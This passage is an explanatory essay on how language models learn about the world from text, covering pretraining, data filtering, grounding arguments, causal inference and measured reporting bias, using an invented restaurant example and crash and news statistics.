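# Why AI systems learn from descriptions of reality, and what this means for the advice they give

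## How a language model comes to know about the world

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly calculating which word or part of a word is likely to come next. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are assistants that run on such models. People use them to write software, draft letters and make decisions, such as whether to see a doctor about a rash or sign a lease. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), at least 700 million people use the leading systems each week.

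Most of the information a model can provide about subjects such as rashes and leases comes from writing. People write about some things far more than others, for their own reasons, so the training corpus (the collection of text, and sometimes images, from which a model learns) does not match the world. A second mismatch arises when someone asks for advice, because the model usually has only the few sentences the user typed, and these can omit or misstate parts of the user's situation.

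### Predicting the next token

Training begins with pretraining, the largest stage. Software splits the corpus into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program looks up the token that did come next and adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make that token slightly more probable given the same text. The program repeats this throughout the corpus. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which was released with the data and code for every stage of its models' training, reports using this procedure on about 5.5 trillion tokens for a model with 32 billion parameters.

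Written out, pretraining minimises the loss

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token at position t and p is the probability the model gave it, given the text so far. Suppose a document reads "The capital of Italy is Rome". A model that gave "Rome" a probability of 0.9 incurs a loss of 0.11 at that token (with natural logarithms). At a probability of 0.01 the loss is 4.61.

In that example the likely word is also the true one. Now suppose that ten web pages contain the words "The Bluebird Café on Mill Street is". Nine continue with "open" and one with "closed". The café shut in March, and the nine pages are old listings that nobody updated. A model that gives "open" a probability of 0.9 and "closed" 0.1 has an average loss of 0.33 over the ten pages. No other probabilities do better, because for any context the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies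 in the text. A model that put 0.99 on "closed", the true word, would have an average loss of 4.15, and training would push it back towards "open".

A language model usually predicts from a long context, in which a detail such as the date at the top of a page can justify a different prediction. Since events shape what people write, a model can often lower its loss by learning regularities of the world itself. Researchers disagree about how much a model can learn about the world this way. But the model is trained to predict text, so the world affects its training only through what appears in that text.

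Shanahan (2022) gives three examples in *Talking About Large Language Models*. A model will complete "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong", say that Frodo Baggins returned to the Shire after the ring was destroyed, and follow "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star". The first completion is a fact about the Moon, the second is a fact within a novel, and the third is a line from a rhyme, but the training objective treats them alike. Shanahan also makes the stronger claim that the mechanisms inside a model cannot be sensitive to whether a sentence is true. However, the objective determines what training rewards and leaves open what a network comes to represent as it gets good at the task. Shanahan allows that models may encode everyday knowledge that no encyclopedia captures.

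Developers still regard this stage as the source of most of a model's ability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes the other methods as mostly ways to harness what a predictor has learned from a very large corpus. The post gives the losses of 13 OpenAI base models on a fixed sample of the company's own code, which it had held out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, used those figures to calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. Prediction is therefore improving fast, but the test again uses text, in this case program code, so it doesn't directly measure how much a model has learned about, say, the restaurant trade.

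### What else current models learn from

Pretraining alone produces a base model, which makes a poor adviser. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to the later stages of training, describes a base model that responds to a quiz question with another question, because quiz questions in its training text usually come one after another. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) points out that base models also reproduce the misinformation in their training text, along with everything else.

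Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers usually start by training the model to imitate good responses to example instructions. Next, people compare answers and pick the better one, a separate network learns to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher with that network. Some methods skip the separate network and train on the comparisons directly. This stage rewards answers that people prefer when they read them, and raters seldom learn how the advice would have turned out.

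Developers can also train a model with checkable rewards. The model attempts a task, and a program tests the result, for example by checking whether the answer to a mathematics problem matches the known one or whether code passes its tests. The training signal then comes from the test result instead of from what people wrote or liked. This requires a test, and no program can quickly tell whether opening a restaurant was a good idea. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company uses reinforcement learning, or training by reward, to get its models to work through a problem at length before they answer. Bengio and colleagues observe that gains in ability increasingly come from techniques developers apply after the initial training.

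The training data has broadened as well. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides a form on which developers describe their data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and over a million hours each of audio and video. Some of the recordings were included as transcripts, captions or metadata, so part of the data listed as video is written description. OpenAI also used conversations from products such as ChatGPT, data generated by earlier GPT models, and examples of office work that experienced professionals created for it. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, reports no audio or video but includes printed texts that the company acquired.

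A model's training data ends at some date. For Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, that date is June 2026, according to Anthropic's system card for the two models. An assistant can use tools to get information that its training data lacks. It can query a search engine while answering and read the pages that come back, run a calculation, or open a file the user has supplied. Developers can also add later news to the standing instructions that a model receives before every conversation. Simon Willison's weblog reproduces a passage of this kind from the instructions for Claude Opus 5. It covers a suspension of access to two Anthropic models under export controls, which happened after the training data ended, and includes an instruction to check for newer information whenever the model can search.

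### Why developers rely on text

Text is plentiful and cheap. Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a foundation's archive of web pages. They put the cost of computing for their 32-billion-parameter model at $2.75 million, none of which paid for finding out anything about the world. That figure covers 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 chips, at two dollars per chip per hour.

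A language model learns from text that records what other people found out through their own effort. The report of a medical trial condenses years of work by clinicians and patients, and a forum post about a broken boiler may describe a problem that took someone a whole weekend. For a model to learn the restaurant trade at first hand, its developer would have to open a great many restaurants and wait for the results.

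Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, argues the opposite side in Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* (2026). He asks readers to imagine a doctor who has never encountered a body and has only read millions of patient reports. The image is a good one, but the reports contain what other people found when they examined those patients. The doctor would still lack tacit knowledge, the know-how that people use but do not or cannot put into words, and would be unable to examine the patient in the waiting room. Quattrociocchi also claims that a model cannot represent truth at all. His evidence is a set of comparisons, including one in which 50 people and six models rated the credibility of news sources. The models' justifications followed patterns of language, while people appealed to outside facts and experience. That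 result bears on how models explain a rating, but it seems thin support for such a general conclusion.

### From a closed restaurant to a piece of advice

The losses are easier to see if we follow one event from start to finish. This example uses an invented restaurant but real crawlers and filters.

Suppose a restaurant with twelve tables closes after two years. The owner knows the takings, the rent, and that the good cook left in the autumn. A supplier knows about the unpaid invoices, and the neighbours notice the dark windows. None of them knows the whole story, and nobody saw the people who read the menu in the window and walked on.

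Only some events get written about, and the accounts are selective. When a restaurant closes, the owner might post a farewell that thanks the regulars and blames energy prices but doesn't mention the cook, while one of the regulars blames the council's parking charges. People tend to leave out whatever is dull, embarrassing or obvious to everyone present, and to add a cause and someone to blame. Researchers use the term "reporting bias" for the resulting difference between how often something happens and how often people write about it.

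Little of this reaches the open web. The accounts stay with the accountant, and the supplier's complaint stays in an inbox. Crawlers will probably miss anything the regular wrote in a members-only group, since OpenAI and Anthropic both say theirs do not bypass paywalls or passwords, though both companies also obtain some private material by agreement. The local newspaper may run a four-paragraph story if there is little other news. Publication also adds material, mainly copies. Other sites reprint the story, and restaurant directories go on listing the place as open.

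The next step is collecting and filtering text, which is unusually well documented for Olmo 3. Ettinger and colleagues removed spam, pages that were too short or too long, pages with too many symbols, and everything that was not in English. This reduced 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates left 9.7 billion, less than four per cent of the original total. Removing duplicates could both hurt and help a model learning about the restaurant. A newspaper story that fifty sites copied word for word shrinks to one document. But where pages were nearly identical, the team kept the most recently collected version, so a directory entry that now reads "permanently closed" could replace an outdated one. From a separate collection of PDF documents, the team dropped any file that was more than 30 per cent tables or more than 20 per cent numbers. A town's register of food licences,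 probably the most complete record of which restaurants opened and shut, is the sort of file this rule would remove.

The team then decided how much weight to give the remaining text. They trained many small models on different mixtures of topics, tested them on benchmark tasks, and chose the mixture they predicted would do best. This greatly increased the share of science and software. Within each topic, a classifier scored pages by their resemblance to examples that included simple explanations and conversations with chatbots, and the training mix repeated the top-scoring pages up to seven times. These are sensible ways to build a capable model, but they mean that how often a fact appears in training depends on engineering choices as well as on what people wrote. None of these steps uses data on how often events happen in the world, such as how often restaurants close.

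During pretraining, the farewell post nudges the model's parameters once or twice among trillions of tokens and may leave no recoverable trace. The pattern that thousands of such posts share, with its rising costs, loyal customers and heavy hearts, does last. It gives the model a general picture of how restaurants fail, which no single post contains. But if someone asks why this particular restaurant closed, the model may draw on that general picture and produce a plausible but false reason that nobody ever gave.

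Some months later a woman is thinking of taking over the empty premises. She tells an assistant that she has 60,000 in savings, that friends love her cooking and that the rent is fair, and asks whether she should go ahead. She doesn't say how much the rent is. She leaves out the previous tenant, whom the agent never mentioned, and her husband's doubts, which she would rather not discuss. She also doesn't know that the bus stop outside will move in the spring. Facts like this, about a particular time, place or person, are local knowledge, and people rarely publish them. Her hope also influences every sentence of her message.

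The model answers from the general picture and the hundred words she wrote. Post-training shapes the reply. If raters liked clear and encouraging answers, she is likely to get one, and it may leave out doubts it should have included. With live search, the model might find the owner's farewell, which mentions energy prices. It might also ask what the rent is. She then reads the answer, probably giving more weight to the parts she was hoping for, and may or may not act on it.

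### Why the two gaps need separate treatment

Omissions and errors that arose before she typed her message belong to the gap between the corpus and the world, while anything she left out or coloured belongs to the gap between her account and her situation. Closing one gap does not close the other. A model with the full books of every restaurant that ever failed would still not know what rent she is about to agree to. If she gave it her lease, her bank statements and photographs of the kitchen, it might still use the wrong base rate, which is how often new restaurants fail in general.

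The two gaps also have different remedies. Better data, or a search that finds the licence register, can help with the base rate. The assistant can learn the rent only by asking her or reading the lease. Human advisers face both gaps too. An accountant has read about the trade and hears the client's version of events, but can also walk down Mill Street at lunchtime and count the customers.

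## What theory says can be learned from text

The accountant who walks down Mill Street can compare what people wrote about a restaurant with the restaurant itself. A model trained only on text cannot make this comparison. Some philosophers and linguists conclude that such a model cannot learn what words mean. Others accept that it can learn a great deal, but argue that no amount of text can determine certain facts, such as how common an event is or what causes it.

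### The dictionary and the octopus

Researchers use "grounding" to mean a connection between words and the things they refer to, for example through perception or action. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) explained why it matters by imagining someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where each entry leads to more Chinese words. Harnad thought this would be difficult for a person who already speaks another language, and impossible for someone learning a first language. Codebreakers sometimes decipher ancient scripts in a similar way, but they can draw on a first language and a lifetime of experience.

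*How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) restates the argument using graph theory. Definitions are circular, so nobody can learn a whole dictionary from definitions alone. But a learner who picks up a suitable set of words in some other way can learn all the rest from definitions. For example, someone who can already recognise horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from a definition.

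Harnad was criticizing computers that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, based only on the symbols' shape. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) notes that he believed the problem could be solved by combining symbols with neural networks. He wanted those networks to learn from sensory input, so a language model that receives only text is still in much the same position as the dictionary reader, even though it is a neural network. Textbooks still teach the objection. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), for example, presents text as ungrounded in the same way that symbols are.

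Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural-language understanding), applied the argument directly to language models. They define form as any observable mark of language, such as ink or bytes, and meaning as the relation between expressions and communicative intents, the things people want to get across by using them. Expressions also have a conventional meaning, which stays constant from one use to the next. Both kinds of meaning link language to something outside it. They argue that a model can learn neither from its training text, which contains only the language.

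Bender and Koller's thought experiment has two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and chatting through an underwater telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. Small talk goes well. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for B's suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, so it falls back on a compliment that B often used, and A may well accept it because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and begs for help making a weapon. The octopus can't give any useful help. When Bender and Koller typed a similar plea into GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, it replied "You're not going to get away with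 this!"

Current assistants give sensible instructions in response to the bear question that the octopus could not answer, since many people have written about what to do when a bear attacks. The octopus had overheard only two people chatting about their days. Bender and Koller reply that the amount of text is irrelevant, because people constantly form new intents and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many responses. This assumes that the octopus can only memorise, but a learner that extracts general rules does not need to store every case.

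They could also answer that good advice about bears doesn't prove understanding. They argue similarly about translation, saying that accurate results from text alone might show only that translation doesn't require understanding. This answer protects the claim about meaning but makes it less relevant to someone who wants to know whether the advice will work.

A different reply starts from computer code. Bender and Koller imagine a model that has read all the Java programs on the code-sharing site GitHub, without seeing any program's inputs or outputs, and is then asked to run one. Colleagues pointed out that public code includes unit tests, short checks that specify what a piece of code should produce from a given input. Bender and Koller accept that a learner could get the meaning of Java from these tests if its developer had equipped it to recognise them, and they call this partial grounding.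 This concession matters beyond code because ordinary prose has plenty of rough equivalents, such as a recipe followed by comments reporting that the cake sank.

Other critics question the definition of meaning. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) separates what an expression means by convention from what a particular speaker intends by it. A model might learn the convention and still misjudge the speaker. Bender and Koller deny that a model could learn even the convention from text, so this reply needs an account of how it could. Potts, Icard and colleagues, writing in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), found no definitive reason why such models could not come to understand language, but did not think it obvious that the models could.

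Bender and Koller's argument applies only to systems trained solely to predict strings of text. They say that a model could learn some meaning from data that adds photographs or labels for how sentences relate. Current assistants also learn from images, ratings and test results, so the argument does not fully apply to them.

### A proof about assertions

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) formalized the dispute over unit tests in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*. A unit test often asserts that two expressions have the same value at some point in a program. The researchers give their learner an "assertion oracle", an imaginary device that correctly answers whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context. This gives the learner more information than any real corpus does.

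The first theorem shows that the learner can succeed if an expression has the same value wherever it appears, as in plain arithmetic. To represent the meaning of "2+6", the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, asks the oracle whether each one has the same value, and stops at the first that does, perhaps "8". It records that string's position in the list. The expression "4+4" leads to the same position, so the learner can always tell whether two expressions are equivalent, even with no experience of the quantities they refer to.

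Merrill and colleagues' second theorem concerns languages in which the value of an expression depends on something hidden. They describe a family of such languages, each made up of tiny programs that check whether a number n is smaller than that language's secret number m. In one of the languages m is infinite, so the check is always true. Suppose a learner has tried every n up to 1,000 and always got "true". Then m could be infinite, or it could be 1,001, in which case the check will fail from then on. However many questions the learner asks, some finite m fits all the answers so far but gives different answers from an infinite m later, so no method can recover the meaning of every language in the family.

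The standard is strict, since the learner must be right for every n, without limit, and may never make a mistake. Merrill and colleagues note that if only numbers up to some maximum matter, the learner can find m by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 questions for a maximum of a million. Without a maximum, sight wouldn't help either, because a person who had watched a finite number of checks still couldn't determine m unless somebody revealed it.

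Merrill and colleagues say their proofs do not cover natural languages, but they expect these to be harder, because the meaning of a word such as "that" can depend on what is happening around the speakers. Real text also lacks an oracle, and the people who write it make mistakes and sometimes lie.

### Working backwards from text to the world

The oracle stands in for people's real tendency to be somewhat more likely to write a sentence if it is true. If the state of the world affects what people write, a learner might be able to infer that state from their writing. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig et al., 2023) gives the example of altitude and temperature. Someone could learn that air gets colder with altitude by taking a thermometer up a mountain or by reading an encyclopedia, because the same physical fact led to both the readings and the article.

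The rules of probability show why prediction can reward working backwards. Let c be the text so far, x the next token and w a possible state of the world. Then

p(x | c) = Σ p(w | c) p(x | w, c)

where the sum runs over all possible states w. The best prediction combines how likely each state of the world is, given the text so far, with what people would write if the world were in that state. A network could in principle reach good predictions by memorising text. But there are far more possible contexts than any network could store, so learning how the world works may often be the easier way to a low loss. Whether trained networks do this is a question for experiments on their internal workings.

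The strength of the argument depends on the last term, p(x | w, c), which varies with the type of text. In a weather station's hourly log, the next temperature depends mostly on the weather, and a model that has learned the daily and seasonal cycles will predict it better. Tide tables and bank statements are similar. A research report depends on what happened in the laboratory, but also on what the researchers thought was worth publishing.

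Predicting text teaches nothing about the world if people would write the same words whatever the world was like. Predicting the rest of "Twinkle twinkle", for example, teaches only the rhyme. Novels contain a lot of ordinary physics, such as dropped glasses breaking, but their writers decide what happens, and fictional detectives nearly always catch the murderer. Fashion writing can help create what it describes, since a colour can be in fashion largely because people have written that it is. When forty-nine directories copy a restaurant listing from another directory, the restaurant influenced only the original, and a reader learns mainly about copying from the rest.

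### Why counting mentions is not enough

Training rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its text, and a short formula shows how far reporting bias can move those from the frequencies in the world. Suppose that N events occur and that a share P(x) of them are of type x. Let r(x) be the reporting rate, the average number of mentions in text per occurrence. People then produce N × P(x) × r(x) mentions of type x. Dividing by the total number of mentions cancels N and gives the share of the text that is about x:

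T(x) = P(x)r(x) / Σ P(y)r(y)

where the sum runs over every type of event y. T matches P only if every type of event has the same reporting rate.

Consider two invented towns, each of which had 100 new restaurants.

| | Northtown | Southtown |
|---|---|---|
| Closed within two years | 50 | 20 |
| Articles per closure | 4 | 10 |
| Still open after two years | 50 | 80 |
| Articles per surviving restaurant | 1 | 0.625 |
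| Total articles about closures | 200 | 200 |
| Total articles about survivors | 50 | 50 |

In both towns 80 per cent of the articles are about closures, yet half the restaurants closed in one town and a fifth in the other. A model trained on simple counts would learn the same thing from each. Ten times as many articles would only make the estimate of 80 per cent more precise. More generally, if events of type x make up a share T(x) of the text, that text is compatible with any true shares P(x) that cover the same types of event, because reporting rates r(x) proportional to T(x)/P(x) would produce it. If r(x) is zero, events of that type never appear in the text.

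Bender and Koller mention four-legged dogs as a case where the distribution of words may not match the distribution of things. Writers seldom say that a dog has four legs, but they are likely to mention it if a dog has three.

Text can also give P directly. A single copy of a council report stating that one in five new restaurants closes within two years could be more informative about P than all 250 articles. But the training loss is computed the same way for that sentence as for any other, so the model would have to learn from other text that official figures tend to match later official figures more closely than anecdotes do.

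Writers also reveal what they consider normal. "The dog has only three legs" implies that dogs usually have more. "Amazingly, it's still open" implies the writer thinks most such places close, while "I was shocked to see it had shut" implies the writer thinks most stay open. These remarks can correct the raw counts, but they reflect the writer's beliefs, which may come from reading the same 200 articles about closures.

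A known base rate in one place can help estimate the rate in another. In Southtown, each closure attracted 16 times as many articles as each survivor. If a neighbouring town has equal numbers of articles about closures and survivors, and its journalists have the same habits, then there was one closure for every 16 survivors, so about 6 per cent closed. Researchers can measure reporting rates wherever someone keeps a proper register, but they have to assume that those rates hold elsewhere.

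### Correlation, causes and reports of experiments

Even the correct base rate would not tell the woman with 60,000 in savings what would happen if she paid for advertising. If restaurants that advertise survive longer, it may be because advertising brings in customers, or because owners with plenty of money can afford both to advertise and to get through a bad winter. If every owner in the records chose whether to advertise, the records could fit either explanation.

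Zečević and colleagues illustrate this with a correlation of 0.79 between a country's chocolate consumption and its number of Nobel laureates, both relative to population. Wealth probably contributes to both. In a toy version, each country tosses three fair coins, one each for wealth, chocolate and science. A country eats a lot of chocolate if its wealth and chocolate coins both land heads, and it has many laureates if its wealth and science coins both do. Half of the countries that eat a lot of chocolate have many laureates. But if someone supplied chocolate to every country, only a quarter of all countries would have many laureates, the same share as before.

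Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for work on causality, distinguishes between what people observe, what would happen if they intervened, and what would have happened if they had acted differently. According to the causal hierarchy theorem, observations cannot uniquely settle questions about interventions unless they are combined with causal assumptions. This matters for advice because a person who asks whether to do something is asking about an intervention.

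Text can contain the causal assumptions, which Zečević and colleagues call a loophole. An article may state that wealth explains the link between chocolate and Nobel prizes, and a model that learns this statement can answer a question about the link correctly without having worked anything out. They conjecture that language models are "causal parrots", which answer causal questions correctly only by reciting such facts.

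The tests by Zečević and colleagues do little to establish their conjecture that language models recite causal facts from their training text. GPT-3, from 2020, correctly answered only 45 per cent of a set of questions such as whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C, but it answered all of them when the prompt included worked examples. GPT-4 answered all of them without examples. The researchers suspect that GPT-4 had seen the questions in training, but say that they cannot prove it. They also say that two of the three steps needed to confirm the conjecture are infeasible or extremely difficult to check. A recited fact can still be good advice, so the conjecture would matter most in situations that nobody has described.

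*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) challenges an earlier step in the argument. A learner that only reads is passive, but the data it reads can come from people who intervened. The results of a trial are still experimental evidence for a learner that reads about the trial instead of running it. The internet also has many accounts of less formal experiments, such as someone changing one setting after another until the printer worked.

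A passive learner can learn how to experiment, as well as the results of individual experiments. In one test, researchers trained a neural network to imitate an expert working with systems of five linked variables. The expert changed each variable in turn, observed the effects, and used them to push a chosen variable as high as possible. In the training examples, variable D never affected variable E. The researchers then gave the network new systems in which D was the strongest influence on E. The network experimented, found the link and scored close to the best possible. Its choices matched the expert's far better than they matched rules based on correlation.

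In another test, Lampinen and colleagues used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. It played a game in which colour, shape or texture determined the right choice, and it could experiment to find out which. The prompt contained four worked examples that covered only two of these properties. Chinchilla applied the method to the third, but only when the examples included explanations or reasoning.

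Pearl argued that a system which only optimises some property of observed data, with no reference to the world outside it, remains at the level of association. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that explanations in text may supply that reference. Their demonstrations were small, though, and they expect active learning to work better in general. The five-variable network also had to be able to intervene when tested, not just observe.

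An assistant that answers a single question usually can't intervene, but it could suggest that the woman do her own experiment by running a market stall for a month before she signs the lease. The reporting problem also applies to experiments, because people choose which ones to write up.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

The arguments so far concern what can be extracted from existing text, but local knowledge is almost never written down. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, described it as knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". For example, an estate agent knows which property has just become available, and a shipper knows of a steamer about to sail half-empty. Hayek, who was arguing against central economic planning, thought this kind of knowledge could not enter statistics, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location,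 quality and other details that may determine whether a particular choice is good.

Hayek's partial answer was the price system. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of users economise without knowing whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal. A model can read prices in text and tables, but they convey only enough for a buyer to adjust and leave out the rest of what the sellers know. The rent on the premises in Mill Street may reflect the bus stop that is about to move, but a model can't learn of the move from the rent alone.

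An assistant has one advantage over Hayek's planner because it can deal with people one at a time, and the person asking often knows the local circumstances. The woman could tell it the rent, the width of the pavement and what the neighbours said, none of which a planning board would have collected. But she has to know which details matter, or the assistant has to ask for them.

Some of what she knows may also be tacit. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that we can know more than we can tell. People recognise a familiar face among thousands without being able to say how, and most cyclists cannot explain how they stay upright. Similarly, a cook can tell by touch when dough is ready, but a recipe that says "knead until elastic" passes on very little of that skill.

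Text can still carry some tacit knowledge that its writers could not have explained. Few English speakers can state the rule that makes "a big red bus" sound right and "a red big bus" sound wrong, but they follow it when they write, and a model can learn it from the results. This works because the skill consists of producing sentences. A model might partly learn to comfort a friend by letter or draft a contract in the same way. Kneading dough is different because the evidence of the skill is in the bread rather than in text.

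### People also rely on what others say

Learning from testimony can work, since people depend on it too. Hardly anyone has checked their own date of birth or seen for themselves that Australia has a capital. Researchers can study what language teaches without the relevant experience by looking at what blind people know about colour, which cannot be heard or touched.

In *Implicit Communication of Word Meaning Through Co-occurrence*, Van Paridon and Lupyan reanalysed data from 12 people blind from birth and 20 sighted people, and added data from 130 sighted students. Participants rated nine colour words on 17 scales, such as cold to hot. Blind and sighted participants gave very similar ratings, although blind participants differed more among themselves. A simple model that had learned only which words appear near each other in fiction also predicted both groups' ratings.

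The researchers then deleted parts of the model's training text to find out where the associations came from. Deleting sentences in which the colour and the adjective appeared together made no meaningful difference. Sentences containing words that connect the two, such as "ice" for blue and cold, mattered more. This suggests that writers can pass on the connection without stating it.

Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours various manufactured objects were likely to have. Blind participants' estimates correlated at 0.59 on average with those of a sighted comparison group, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people. Blind people often reasoned from an object's purpose, for example that a fairy-tale book would be colourful because colours attract children. Estimates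 from a text-only version of GPT-4 correlated at 0.50 with those of both groups. Its explanation of its answer about instruction manuals referred to ones it had "seen", although it had only processed text.

These studies support the view that a learner can infer unstated facts from language, but they also show where language falls short. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition of typical animal colors*, examined how often text pairs an animal with a colour. They cite the philosopher Paul Grice, whose account of conversation explains why speakers leave out what their listeners already know, such as that a dog has four legs.

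*Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes earlier research in which blind and sighted people agreed that elephants are larger than bears and cows, but only sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows. Some associations also seem weaker without sight. In *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found that people blind from an early age also thought red heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people did.

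Blind people are an imperfect comparison for a language model, because they have bodies and other senses and can ask a friend what she meant. Bender and Koller stress how much children depend on such contact. In one experiment they cite, infants learning English picked up Mandarin speech sounds from a person in the room but not from television or radio. This is good evidence about how infants learn, but weaker evidence about what a program can extract from trillions of tokens, far more than any child will hear.

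Theory can show that inference from text is possible in some cases and impossible in others, but it rarely gives the size of an error. In a town where 20 per cent of new restaurants close, if each closure attracts ten per cent more articles than each survivor, closures make up about 22 per cent of the articles, which is close to the true rate. If each closure attracts 16 times as many, the figure is 80 per cent. The formula is the same in both cases, and finding out which case applies requires counting both the restaurants and the articles.

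## Comparing what is written with what happens

Researchers measure reporting bias by comparing how often something is mentioned in text with how often it happened. Gordon and Van Durme (2013) did this for a handful of subjects in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, using Google's counts of short phrases in about a trillion words of web pages from around 2006. They were writing for people who built programs to collect general facts from text and who often assumed that claims that appeared more often were more likely to be true.

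That assumption works some of the time. Knext, one of these programs, extracted 327 instances of the claim that the Earth may revolve around the Sun and 126 of the reverse claim. But it extracted almost a million instances of the claim that a person may have eyes and fewer than 1,600 of the claim that a person may have a spleen. An earlier evaluation of 480 Knext claims found that those extracted at least twice were more acceptable than those extracted once, but that further repetition made little difference.

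### Murder, breathing and lost races

In the web text, "murdered" appeared nearly four times as often as "breathed", and "was late" about 15 times as often as "was on time". "Won the race" appeared 66,011 times and "lost the race" 10,430 times, although most races have at least as many losers as winners.

Some of these comparisons are weaker than they look. People who lose a race may prefer to write that they ran in it, and phrases of that kind occurred another 22,512 times. Even if losers wrote all of them, losers would be mentioned only half as often as winners. "Inhaled" occurred nearly six times as often as "exhaled", probably in part because doctors prescribe inhaled medicines.

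Gordon and Van Durme offer five hypotheses about what people report:

1. The more people expect something, the less likely they are to make it the point of a sentence. Someone who says they paid for a book won't usually add that they then owned it.
2. People mention what they value even if it is unsurprising. A report on a forest fire will cover the houses it destroyed and probably ignore the chipmunks.
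3. People leave out trivial facts even if they are unusual, such as a scratch on someone's left bicep.
4. The bias varies by genre, so sports pages over-report matches and a business newspaper over-reports business.
5. Some basic knowledge never gets stated, for example that an object cannot be in two places at once.

The paper illustrates these hypotheses but doesn't test them, and the first two can make opposite predictions. Brown hair is common, which should keep it out of text, but people like to describe each other, so it still gets more mentions than red hair (594,997 against 382,989). With both hypotheses on the list, it is hard to think of a count that would contradict it. The first does seem to apply to pictures too, since *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026), a paper on image captions, notes that "green banana" is a likelier phrase than "yellow banana". The fifth looks doubtful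 for a corpus of trillions of tokens, because somebody has probably written most of these things down by now, and Gordon and Van Durme's own paper states several of them.

Selection also affects who gets into the record. Gordon and Van Durme repeat a story told by Douglas Lenat, whose Cyc project tried to give a computer common sense through facts entered by hand. In the story, the program inferred that everyone born before 1900 had been famous, because its data contained only famous people from that period. Giving some entries more weight could not have corrected this, since the obscure people had no entries.

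### Mentions per crash

Gordon and Van Durme's figures for crashes are the most useful because they include recorded crashes and mileages from US transport statistics for 2006. Dividing mentions of crashes by recorded crashes gives the reporting rate.

| | Crashes | Miles travelled per crash | Web mentions | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 387,562 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
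| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 122,209 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Plane | 83 | 79,746,988 | 603,933 | 7,300 |

A plane crash therefore gets about 18,000 times as many mentions as a car crash. Planes account for 23 per cent of the mentions in the table but only about one in 53,500 of the crashes.

Someone deciding whether to fly or drive would want to know the risk per mile. If they had only the web text and the mileages, and counted mentions of crashes instead of crashes, they would find about one mention per million miles for cars and 91 for planes. They would conclude that flying is nearly 90 times as dangerous as driving. But according to the crash records, planes travel about 200 times as far per crash as cars do.

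These ratios are only illustrative. The web text came from many countries and mentions crashes from any year, including some in films and novels, while the records cover one country for one year and count any event that damaged a plane. A famous air disaster can also attract mentions for decades. Many of the 4.3 million car crashes presumably did little harm, so a comparison based on deaths would probably give a smaller ratio. Even if these problems inflated the ratio a hundredfold, a plane crash would still get 180 times as many mentions as a car crash.

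A skew towards the interesting can also be useful. Gordon and Van Durme point out that a program which learns that John is a person should infer that he probably has a job, not that he has skin cells, although the second is more certain. An adviser also needs to know what people care about. The skew does harm when someone estimates a risk by how often it is mentioned.

### Causes of death in the news

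Researchers can match newspaper articles with records from the same country and year. *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025), published by the global statistics site Our World in Data, did this for the United States in 2023. It compared deaths from 15 causes, about 76 per cent of all deaths, with articles from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Fox News website.

*Does the news reflect what we die from?* (Acisu, 2025), the methodology document for the article, explains how the team did the counting. They searched an archive of online news for lists of keywords, such as "heart attack" and "high blood pressure" for heart disease. They kept only articles in which related words appeared more than once, mainly to remove obituaries and other passing mentions. For strokes, they excluded articles that mentioned golf. They also ran the searches on a collection of more than 200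 US news sources. The percentages below come from the analysis code that Our World in Data released.

| Cause | Deaths | New York Times | Washington Post | Fox News | Over 200 US sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 29.5 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
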